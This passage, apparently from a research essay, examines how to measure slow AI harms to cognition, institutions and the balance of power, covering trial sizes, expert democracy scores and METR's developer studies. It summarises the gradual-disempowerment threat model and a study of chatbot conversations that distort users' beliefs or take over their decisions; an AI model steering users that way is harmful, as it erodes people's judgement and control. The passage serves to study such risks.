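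Some effects may grow over time. Pupils who don't master fractions, for example, will struggle with algebra and then with everything that depends on it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which even brief help from AI made people give up sooner on later problems. If that habit lasted, it would affect far more than the original task, but the researchers leave open whether the effect accumulates or wears off with daily use.

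Other effects probably fade. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* that early results can reflect novelty or users' faith in a new tool. Later, people learn what the tool is good for, use it in ways its designers didn't intend, or abandon it. A three-week trial may end while they are still exploring.

An effect can even reverse over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, narrowing the gap by about 0.36 points each time. Had both trends continued after the trial ended, the warm chatbots' remaining 4-point advantage would have disappeared after about 11 more conversations, or perhaps two weeks, and users would then have begun to find the cold ones more engaging. Nobody knows whether the trends would have continued, since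 people's opinions rarely change at a constant rate for long.

Only measurements repeated over years can show how an effect develops. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (Etchie and Taiwo, 2026) proposes a study of this kind, which has no results yet. It would follow middle-school pupils through high school and beyond. The software would give hints and feedback, log how pupils used it, and link those logs to later academic results where schools agree to share them. The follow-up is long partly because the benefits of many school programmes fade as pupils move on to new teachers and courses.

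The plan would also test a carefully restricted tutor, as the Tennessee trial did, so it might miss the harms of unrestricted chatbots. Etchie and Taiwo suggest either randomly choosing some schools to go without the system throughout, or introducing it to all schools in stages, in random order (a stepped-wedge rollout). Headteachers might prefer the staged version because every school eventually gets the system. But once the last school has joined, no comparison group remains, and the youngest pupils could still be years away from leaving school.

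## How would damage to cognition, institutions or the balance of power be measured?

Researchers already have good tests of reading and arithmetic. Political scientists publish yearly scores for the health of democracies, although they disagree about how much to trust them. The balance of power is the hardest of the three to measure, because there is no agreed way to tell whether people still control the decisions made in their name.

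### Testing people with and without AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every few years, and adults in literacy and numeracy about once a decade. Each round uses a new sample, so the results show how a population's skills have changed but not which people changed. A study of AI would need to test the same people repeatedly, perhaps every two years, and record how they used AI in between.

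Questionnaires are a poor substitute for tests. Mitchell and colleagues list established scales for mental effort, confidence and dependence on chatbots, but they also cite research in which users overestimated how much a model helped them and misjudged how much they depended on it. Some researchers use software to estimate people's traits from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. The estimates will become even weaker as AI writes more of the text.

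Researchers could give people a reasoning test without AI and a similar one with it. The first would measure what people can do alone, which matters when the tool fails or somebody has to check its output, and the second would measure what they can get done in ordinary life. If the average score without AI fell from 60 to 50 over twenty years while the average with AI rose from 75 to 95, the rise might come entirely from better software, so it would reveal little about people's own abilities.

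A decline in a skill would not prove harm, because a skill can lose its value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values.

Researchers could also distinguish an obsolete skill from a damaged one by giving people AI answers that contain deliberate mistakes and counting how many they catch. Someone who can't do long division but notices that an answer is ten times too large has kept the part of arithmetic they still need.

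*Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) proposes letting people get used to AI and then withdrawing it to see how much they depend on it. The timing of the test would matter, since people may do badly on their first day without AI simply because their routine has been disrupted. If their scores recover after two weeks of practice, the skill had weakened only temporarily.

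### What courts and offices already record

Trust surveys are probably the cheapest way to track institutions over time. Every year, a polling organisation can ask a new sample of people the same question about how much they trust the courts or the tax office. But trust doesn't always track performance. People may keep trusting an office that answers quickly and politely, even if nobody there can explain its decisions any more. Trust can also fall because journalists have exposed a fault that had existed for years.

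Performance records measure the harm more directly. Courts record how long cases take and how often higher courts overturn their judgments, schools record exam results, and regulators record inspections and penalties. For the benefits office in Smuha's example, useful records would include how often appeals succeed and how long staff take to correct mistakes.

AI can change what these records mean. If 100 claimants appeal each year and 30 win, the success rate is 30%. Once chatbots make appeals easy to write, 300 people might appeal and 50 win. The success rate would fall to 17%, and the office's original decisions would seem to have improved even though they hadn't changed.

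An auditor could avoid this problem by slipping files with known errors into the office's ordinary work. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests this as a test of whether people are "rubber-stamping" AI decisions. One reply objects that such tests mostly catch failures someone thought to look for, and that staff may fail to act on a problem because they fear liability. The auditor should therefore count the errors staff correct, not only those they notice.

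### How experts score a democracy

Some qualities of institutions leave no usable record. Anyone can look up whether a parliament has the right to investigate the government, but judging whether the parliament does so in practice takes knowledge of the country. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, based at the University of Gothenburg, therefore collects ratings from a pool of more than 4,000 experts, typically five for each country and year.

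Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* how the project combines V–Dem's expert ratings. For example, experts rate a country's freedom from political killings from 0, for systematic killings that top leaders typically approve, to 4, for none. Two experts can agree on the facts and still choose different scores, because they draw the line between "somewhat" and "mostly" in different places.

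V-Dem's statistical model allows for differences in how strictly experts score. It treats an expert's impression of a country as the true level plus some error, and it gives each expert their own cut-offs between scores. For example, two experts may both correctly see a country's level as 0.5. If the lenient one requires 0.3 for a score of 3 and the strict one requires 0.8, the first will give a 3 and the second a 2. The model estimates these cut-offs from cases that several experts have rated. Some experts rate a second country, and many rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries.

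Even so, the scores are uncertain. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) reports that the standard deviation among experts answering the same question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or almost one point. The disagreement is greatest for poorer and less democratic countries. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) puts the disagreement at about 0.25 points for Denmark and Switzerland and 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Scores can also change because experts leave the project. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* advise against using any score based on three or fewer ratings.

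V-Dem publishes a range with each score and treats a change as significant when the two ranges do not overlap. A slow decline may therefore take years to show. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, found it hard to see a global trend in year-to-year changes, but over the ten years to 2022, 32 countries had clearly declined and 11 had clearly improved.

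Researchers could add questions about harm from AI to V-Dem, which was not designed to detect it. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) describes an expert survey of states' capacity to regulate the internet. A similar survey could cover whether officials can explain and overturn decisions made with AI.

### Have the experts become stricter?

The model cannot correct for a change in standards that all the experts share. A rating depends on the distance between a country's true level and the expert's cut-offs. If every cut-off rises by 0.2, the ratings will be the same as if every country had declined by 0.2:

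(cut-off + 0.2) − true level = cut-off − (true level − 0.2)

The model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time, so it would report the stricter ratings as a decline in democracy.

V-Dem's average scores fell in the decade to 2021, but measures that need less judgement showed little decline. For instance, ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders had not evaded term limits more often. Little and Meng suspect that coder bias explains at least part of the gap, though they accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods.

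Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom run V-Dem, reply that elected leaders now tend to weaken the courts and the press instead of stuffing ballot boxes, so election results miss much of the damage. Freedom House, an American organisation whose own ratings had recorded 17 years of decline, gives a similar defence in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model probably could not adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time. They also report that experts on the years 1789 to 1920 tend to be less strict than those on recent years.

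Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether pessimism about the world affects experts' views of their own countries. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide, and asked a random half about the global trend first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval −0.11 to 0.02). This group also rated the trend in local restaurants lower, at 0.63 against 0.71, and that difference was statistically significant.

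Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global pessimism out of judgements about their own subject. Their experiment supports this only modestly, because the estimate for democracy points in the same direction as the one for restaurants. The experiment also only changed the order of two questions, which is a much weaker influence than ten years of gloomy news. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of the suspected bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy, but it could not test for the bias directly either.

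There is little evidence so far that experts' standards have drifted much, but a study of AI might run for several decades, and researchers would need a way to check. They could use V-Dem's vignettes, which describe imaginary countries for experts to score. If experts in 2045 give a description a lower score than experts gave the same one in 2025, their standards have probably risen. V-Dem rewrites vignettes that work badly, so a long study should keep some of them unchanged. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, which gives them a longer frame of reference.

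### Which steps of gradual disempowerment could anyone observe?

The argument that governments serve citizens partly because they need them is part of a longer one by Kulveit and colleagues. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because all three depend on people's work. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken and institutions drift away from what people want. AI may also help institutions that already profit from harming people to do so more effectively. The drift can spread, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby for weaker rules. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes.

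The early part of this process would be fairly easy to observe. Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, and economists can estimate it every year from national statistics. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. A fall to 40% would suggest that the economy depended much less on human work. Tax records could show how much of a government's revenue came from wages, and payrolls could show how many police officers and soldiers it still needed.

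It would be much harder to show that institutions serve people less because they need people less. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of institutions' dependence on people is hard to recognise, because nobody has seen a society without it. Labour's share of income can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker unions. A government could protect people's incomes by taxing AI profits and sharing out the revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would leave citizens dependent on the state, so household income would be a poor guide to their influence.

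*Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Researchers can check that assumption as the years pass, but they cannot observe in advance whether a loss of influence will be permanent.

Concentration of ownership is easier to measure. Economists often square each owner's share and add up the results. If four firms each own a quarter of the computing power used for AI, the total is 0.25. If one firm owns 70% and three others own 10% each, it is 0.52. A regulator could publish this figure every year if firms had to report what they owned. However, owners don't always decide how their computing power is used, since they also rent it out.

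*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes finding out who makes the decisions by identifying the groups that can settle a question. On a panel of three officials who decide by majority, any two can settle a case. If the rule changes so that an AI system's recommendation stands unless all three object, two officials can no longer overrule it, and one official's support is enough for it to stand. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track such changes over time. The end point in their model is a single group that settles everything.

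But the three officials may keep the right to overrule the system and never use it. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, and deciding which forms of influence matter requires value judgements. Records of AI use would help only partly. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments?* notes that it can be unclear what counts as "official use" of a chatbot. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects indicators of AI's role in society, but adoption figures do not show whether a minister uses AI to help understand a bill or as a substitute for reading it.

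### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured a more personal loss of control. Two of the four had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They had AI models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on whether they could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or let AI make personal decisions for them.

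The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

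On the other hand, the AI raters may have rated some conversations as severe that weren't. Their ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A rater that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that even a small error rate could greatly inflate their number. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the reported 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

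They also examined more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose over that period. They rated every month's conversations the same way, so a change of method cannot explain the rise, but a change in who leaves feedback could. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. Users also approved of the risky conversations more often than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor measure of this harm.

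Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone became more dependent over the years. They also distinguish what they measured from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### When AI changes the instruments

AI could also distort the measurements. Weidmann and colleagues cite research showing that AI models can reproduce the answers people gave in surveys, so machine-written answers might look plausible. Suppose trust in the courts fell from 60% to 40%, but machines wrote 30% of the survey answers and those still reflected 60% trust. The survey would then show 46% trust, missing 6 points of the 20-point fall. Interviewing people face to face would largely prevent this, but it would cost more.

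Experts who consult AI could cause a similar problem. Weidmann and colleagues asked two AI models V-Dem's questions about 171 countries. GPT-4o gave scores that were 0.28 points lower than the experts' on average, and Llama 3.1 gave scores that were 0.5 points higher. Both models are now old, but they show how scores around the world could jump without any political change if many experts came to rely on one model and its maker then replaced it.

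*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tested newer models, found that all of them did worse on V-Dem scores that had changed since the previous year. This weakness matters even more for a long study, because those are the scores that would reveal a decline. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that AI models tend towards the consensus view and draw too heavily on recent, Western and English-language sources.

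In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann suggest a more cautious use of AI. It would give V-Dem's experts background information and references, which the experts would then verify. The experts do not currently record the facts behind their scores, so this material could help someone in 2045 understand a score from 2025. But five experts who read the same briefing might all repeat the same mistake, and the statistical model could then wrongly treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

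### Combining measures with different faults

Imperfect measures can still be convincing together if they go wrong for different reasons. If three measures each have a 10% chance of wrongly showing a decline, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 1,000. Errors can also cancel out. When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the scores from their two AI models, the gap with the experts shrank to about 0.1 points because one model's scores were too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. They knew this only because they had the experts' scores. If both models' scores had been too pessimistic, they would have been similar but wrong.

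There are fewer independent measures of democracy than there are democracy indices. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Codebook v10* (2026) lists Freedom House's ratings among the sources for its indices, so the two organizations' scores will agree partly because they share data.

For the benefits office, researchers could track how many of the planted errors are caught, how long real mistakes take to correct, and what claimants say in face-to-face interviews. A surge in AI-written appeals might slow corrections, but it would not make the planted errors harder to spot. If all three measures worsened over ten years, faulty measurement would be unlikely to explain it. Researchers should name their measures in advance to reduce the risk of false alarms from testing many outcomes. They would also need enough offices or countries to tell whether AI was the cause.

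## How large would a study have to be?

The size of a study depends mostly on the size of the harm it is meant to detect. A trial of fewer than 800 people could detect a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, about as large as the one in the Turkish maths trial. Detecting a loss a quarter of that size would take more than 12,000 people. A study of harms to national institutions would have to compare whole countries, and there are too few of them.

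### From the size of an effect to the number of people

Suppose a lottery splits N people into two equal groups, one with AI and one without, and researchers later compare the groups' average scores on a reasoning test. The averages will differ a little by chance even if AI has no effect. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference. If scores are measured in standard deviations, each group's average has a variance of 2/N, because each group has N/2 people. The difference between the averages therefore has a variance of 4/N, and its square root, 2/√N, is the standard error.

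At the usual 5% threshold, an observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

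minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2/√N = 5.6/√N

Rearranging this gives the number of people a trial needs:

N = 31.4 / effect²

A trial needs 785 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD), about 12,600 for 0.05 SD and about 78,500 for 0.02 SD. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The Cambridge-Somerville study, with 506 boys, could detect effects down to about 0.25 SD.

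The formula also shows when a longer trial can use fewer pupils. In the earlier example, pupils lose 0.02 SD of reasoning ability every six months. If they never recover, a trial would need 78,500 pupils to detect the gap after six months but only about 200 after ten years, when the gap has reached 0.4 SD. If they recover half the gap every six months, it never exceeds 0.04 SD, and the trial would need nearly 20,000 pupils however long it ran.

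### Why a loss of 0.05 SD could matter

Nobody would notice a loss of 0.05 SD in daily life. If AI users lost that much, a randomly chosen non-user would outscore a randomly chosen user 51.4% of the time, instead of 50%.

But programmes meant to improve learning rarely achieve much more. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 large school trials funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and a US government centre, and found an average gain of 0.06 SD. The paper also cites an estimate that pupils of about eleven gain 0.23 SD in reading over a year, so a loss of 0.05 SD would equal about a fifth of a year's progress.

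A small average loss can also affect many people in a large population. If 10% of a country's 50 million adults read too poorly to understand a tenancy agreement, and reading scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.05 standard deviations for everyone would raise that share to 10.9%, or about 450,000 more people. The same average loss could come from one person in twenty losing a full standard deviation while everyone else loses nothing, which would be a much graver harm to the people affected.

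A large sample does not protect a study against attrition, however. If 5% of the AI group drop out, and these people would have scored 1 SD below the group's average, the remaining members will look about 0.05 SD better than the full group, which is enough to hide the harm.

### Pupils in the same school are alike

The formula assumes that a lottery assigns each person separately. A trial of AI in schools would more likely assign whole schools. Pupils at the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so a second pupil from one school adds less information than a pupil from somewhere else. Researchers allow for this by multiplying N by the "design effect":

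design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here *m* is the number of pupils tested in each school, and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. According to *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025), the statistician Kish introduced the idea for surveys, and Donner and colleagues later applied it to trials.

With 100 pupils per school and an *r* of 0.10, the design effect is 10.9, so detecting a loss of 0.05 SD would take about 137,000 pupils in 1,370 schools. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of *r* between 0 and 0.20. The upper end is realistic for some subjects. *Improving the Design of Evaluations that Include Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Mulolli, Hedberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found about 20% of the variation in American science scores lies between schools.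 With an *r* of 0.20, the trial would need about 2,600 schools.

Testing more pupils in each school barely helps. With an *r* of 0.10, a trial that tested 1,000 pupils per school would still need about 1,270 schools. Testing only 20 per school would raise the number of schools to about 1,820 but cut the number of pupils from about 1.27 million to 36,400. If tests are expensive and schools are willing, testing 20 per school is much better. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises researchers to worry more about the number of groups than their size.

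Current trials of AI tutors fall well short of this. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes a one-year trial of an AI maths tutor with about 15,000 pupils in 28 British schools. If the trial randomly assigned individual pupils, it could detect an effect of about 0.046 SD. Because it assigns 84 whole year groups instead, Goel expects the smallest detectable effect to be 0.17 to 0.24 SD, even after adjusting for earlier marks. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) estimated a gain of 0.32 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. That is good evidence of a benefit, but the trial could not have detected a harm of 0.05 SD.

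Assigning pupils individually avoids the design effect, but classmates may share what they learn. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a trial that assigns 1,200 pupils this way. Its main comparison, between two versions of an AI tutor, has 99.2% power to detect a difference of 0.2 SD but only 58.6% power to detect one of 0.1 SD.

The typical trial that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed had 2,386 pupils and a minimum detectable effect of 0.17 SD. Such a trial would detect a true loss of 0.05 SD only about 13% of the time. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, found no appreciable improvement in the precision of EEF trials up to 2025 and put the average cost of a trial at about £500,000. To detect 0.05 SD, a typical trial would have to be about twelve times as large, which would cost roughly £6 million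 if costs rose in proportion. A government could afford that but might struggle to find enough schools. Nevill, in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, reports that the EEF's 150 trials had involved more than half the schools in England.

A study would need fewer schools if it used a narrower test. Sims and colleagues report a typical effect of 0.17 SD on tests close to what a programme teaches, against 0.10 SD on broad standardised tests. Detecting the larger effect takes about a third as many participants. Researchers studying AI might test the exact kind of problem that pupils hand to a chatbot. They would find a change sooner, but a drop in one skill is weaker evidence of harm than a drop in general reasoning.

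### There are only about 190 countries

For many harms to institutions, the unit of study is the country, and interviewing more of its citizens does not add another case.

Even if a lottery could decide which half of the world's countries let AI into government, the minimum detectable effect would be 5.6/√40, or 0.89 SD, with 40 countries and 0.41 SD with 190. The standard deviation now measures how widely countries differ. In a ranking of 190 countries by the independence of their courts, a loss of 0.41 SD would take a country from the middle to about 125th place, and a loss of 0.89 SD would take it to about 155th.

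Even these figures are slightly too low. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that studies with few groups usually need a stricter threshold than 1.96. Here, that would raise the figure for 40 countries to about 0.91 SD. Countries also influence one another. The European Union's 27 members share a law on AI, so they do not provide 27 independent tests of AI regulation.

Scoring every country each year adds little information because a country's scores closely resemble one another. Thirty yearly scores for 190 countries make 5,700 scores. If the correlation between scores from the same country is 0.9, the design effect is 27.1, and the 5,700 scores contain about as much information as 210 independent ones.

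Adjusting for each country's starting level helps much more. Denmark's courts scored well last year and will probably score well next year, whatever happens with AI. If researchers subtract what the starting scores predict, less accidental variation remains. They write R² for the share of the variation in later scores that the starting scores predict, and the adjustment works like this:

adjusted minimum detectable effect = unadjusted effect × √(1 − R²)

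With an R² of 0.9, a study of 190 countries could detect an effect of 0.13 SD instead of 0.41.

This help fades with time. Mulolli and colleagues note that older test results predict pupils' scores less well than recent ones, and the same must be true of countries, which have coups, wars and reforms. Suppose R² is 0.9 after five years and shrinks by the same proportion every five years after that. The minimum detectable effects, in SD, would be:

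| Years since the start | R² | 40 countries | 190 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

A study can therefore detect a slow harm only if the harm grows faster than the study loses precision. If AI lowered a country's score by 0.01 SD a year, a study of 190 countries could detect the damage after about 27 years, and a study of 40 countries after about 80. If the damage built up twice as fast, the study of 190 countries could detect it after about eight years. A real study would do worse, because nobody will ever assign AI to governments by lottery, and any use of AI in the comparison countries would shrink the difference between the groups.

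Researchers can find more cases by studying smaller institutions. A trial that assigned AI to half of 400 benefits offices could detect an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, or a smaller one after adjusting for each office's past record. It could show whether offices with AI become worse at correcting their mistakes, but not whether the national government had come to depend less on its citizens.

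### Rare but severe outcomes

Some harms might be rare but severe. Suppose one non-user in 1,000 has a severe mental breakdown in a given year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises the risk to 1.2 in 1,000. Among 100 million heavy users, that would mean 20,000 more breakdowns a year. A trial would need about 860,000 people to detect the increase. Even if the chatbot doubled the risk, the trial would need about 47,000 people.

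A trial with no breakdowns at all would offer little comfort. If nobody breaks down among 2,000 users, the true rate could still be 1.5 in 1,000, since at that rate a group of 2,000 would escape entirely about 5% of the time. (As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after zero cases is 3 divided by the number of people.)

Researchers have occasionally run randomised trials large enough to study rare outcomes. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin's *Health Insurance and Mortality* studied letters that the US tax authority sent to 3.9 million households which had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance. The letters led more people to get insured, and deaths among middle-aged adults fell over the following two years. The letters were cheap, with printing and postage costing about $63 for each extra year of coverage, according to NBER's *Informational Letters About Tax Penalties for Underinsurance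 Raised Insurance Coverage*. The researchers could also use government records instead of interviewing millions of people. An AI company could run a similar trial by switching a feature on for millions of randomly chosen users, but it would need permission to link their accounts to health records.

There are too few countries for a trial to reliably detect even some large effects. Suppose that over a decade, democracy breaks down in 10% of countries that don't use AI in government and in 20% of countries that do. A trial would need about 390 countries to detect that difference reliably, roughly twice as many as exist.

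### Many outcomes and many groups

Because AI might do harm in many ways, researchers will want to measure many outcomes, which creates the same risk of false alarms as in the Cambridge-Somerville study. With 20 outcomes, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 20 and test each outcome at 0.25%. Detecting a loss of 0.05 SD would then take about 23,900 people instead of 12,600.

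*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number to about 21,300. It also recommends choosing a single main outcome in advance. This prevents researchers from picking whichever result looks most striking, but they might then give little attention to an unexpected harm, such as those Joan McCord reported. The guidelines reduce this risk by recommending that researchers list possible harms beforehand, including loss of skill, and report all of them whether or not they are statistically significant.

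The guidelines also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when no earlier evidence exists, which is poorly suited to slow harms. Even a trial planned for 0.3 SD would have about 590 people and would detect a loss of 0.05 SD less than 2% of the time.

Comparing effects between groups requires an even larger sample. To learn whether AI harms children more than adults, researchers must estimate the effect separately in each group and subtract one estimate from the other. If each group is half the sample, each estimate has twice the variance of an estimate from the whole sample, and the difference between them has four times the variance. A study that could detect an average effect of 0.05 SD with 12,600 people would need about 50,000 to detect a 0.05 SD difference between the effects on children and adults.

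But an average alone can mislead. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people on low incomes. *The High-benefit Approach* reports that the insurance had no significant effect on average blood pressure, but that a later analysis found a subgroup whose blood pressure had improved. *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* reports that 89,824 people entered the lottery and 12,229 of them were in the sample for the in-person survey. A similar analysis might find that AI harms a minority even when the average looks reassuring. Researchers would then have to confirm the finding in new data, in case it was a false alarm.

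### When a study finds nothing

Researchers often treat a statistically nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed such a result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles make this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly mention that the study may have missed a real effect.

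How much a null result should reassure anyone depends on the study's power. A minister might think it equally likely that an AI tutor sets pupils back by 0.05 SD and that it does no harm. A typical school trial, with 13% power, would produce a null result 87% of the time if the tutor were harmful and 95% of the time if it were harmless. After a null result, the minister should still put the chance of harm at 48%, compared with 17% if the trial had 80% power.

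Weak studies also exaggerate the harms they detect. In the typical school trial, a measured loss is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.12 SD. A true loss of 0.05 SD would therefore appear more than twice its real size whenever the trial detected it.

A result's confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is significant. Sims and colleagues cite a trial of a teaching method called Embedding Formative Assessment, which found a gain of 0.10 SD with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. The result was not significant, but it would be odd to conclude that the method does nothing when the best estimate is above the average effect in such trials.

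Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains how researchers can go further and show that any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, they name the smallest effect that would concern them. Afterwards, they check whether the interval excludes effects of that size or larger. Suppose they choose a loss of 0.05 SD, and three studies of an AI tutor report:

- 500 pupils, no average difference, and an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. The tutor might be doing serious harm or a lot of good.
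- 50,000 pupils, no average difference, and an interval from −0.02 to 0.02. A loss of 0.05 SD is very unlikely.
- 50,000 pupils, an average loss of 0.03 SD, and an interval from −0.05 to −0.01 (−0.048 to −0.012 before rounding). The tutor does harm, but less than the researchers had decided to worry about.

The first two studies found the same average and would both report "no significant effect", but only the second is evidence of safety. The third would report a significant harm. Kirk and colleagues' finding on warm chatbots and emotional health is like the second study's.

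Ruling out a harm takes about as many people as detecting it. If AI has no effect, a trial of 12,600 people has an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes a loss of 0.05 SD. The equivalence test, Halsey's formal version of this method, uses a 90% interval, so it needs somewhat fewer people if harm is the only concern.

Large trials can therefore provide evidence that something has no effect. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis counted a trial as supporting either an effect or no effect if its data were at least three times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. By this standard, 38% of the trials supported no effect, 23% supported an effect, and 40% were uninformative.

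Choosing the smallest effect of concern is harder than testing for it, and Murphy and colleagues found that none of the 599 articles they examined had named one. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on whether people trust a chatbot less when they think it is politically biased, set one in advance. It was 0.15 SD, equivalent to the chatbot losing a quarter of its persuasive power, but the researchers admit, "We have no scientific justification for this number." A study of slow harm could base its figure on consequences instead, such as how many more adults would be unable to understand a tenancy agreement. It should publish the figure before anyone sees the results, because otherwise researchers could choose one that their interval excludes.

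Small studies can also contribute if researchers combine them. About twelve typical school trials, each too small to detect a loss of 0.05 SD, could together detect it if they studied similar tools and used comparable tests. Researchers would also have to publish every result, since leaving out the disappointing ones would bias the combined estimate, however many pupils it included.

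## Can a comparison group without AI be kept for decades?

All of these sample sizes apply only if one group uses AI and the other goes without it throughout the study. Researchers are very unlikely to maintain that difference for decades. Some people will refuse to join a study that might forbid them AI, some of those who join will use it anyway, and others will drop out. It would be easier to compare people who start using AI early with people who start late, or one kind of AI with another, but these comparisons would answer a narrower question.

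### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice tried to compare work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt. The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI.

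The programmers' tasks took 19% longer when the coin toss allowed AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and outside machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers knew their code extremely well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or later AI systems.

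Participants in this experiment had to give up very little. The coin toss ruled out AI for 110 tasks in total, or about 14 hours of work per person at roughly two hours a task. Most participants kept to the rule, and Becker and colleagues found three breaches in 54 screen recordings.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It covered more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the results unreliable, mainly because many more programmers had declined to take part so that they would not have to work without AI. METR (2026) published the estimates anyway:

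| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
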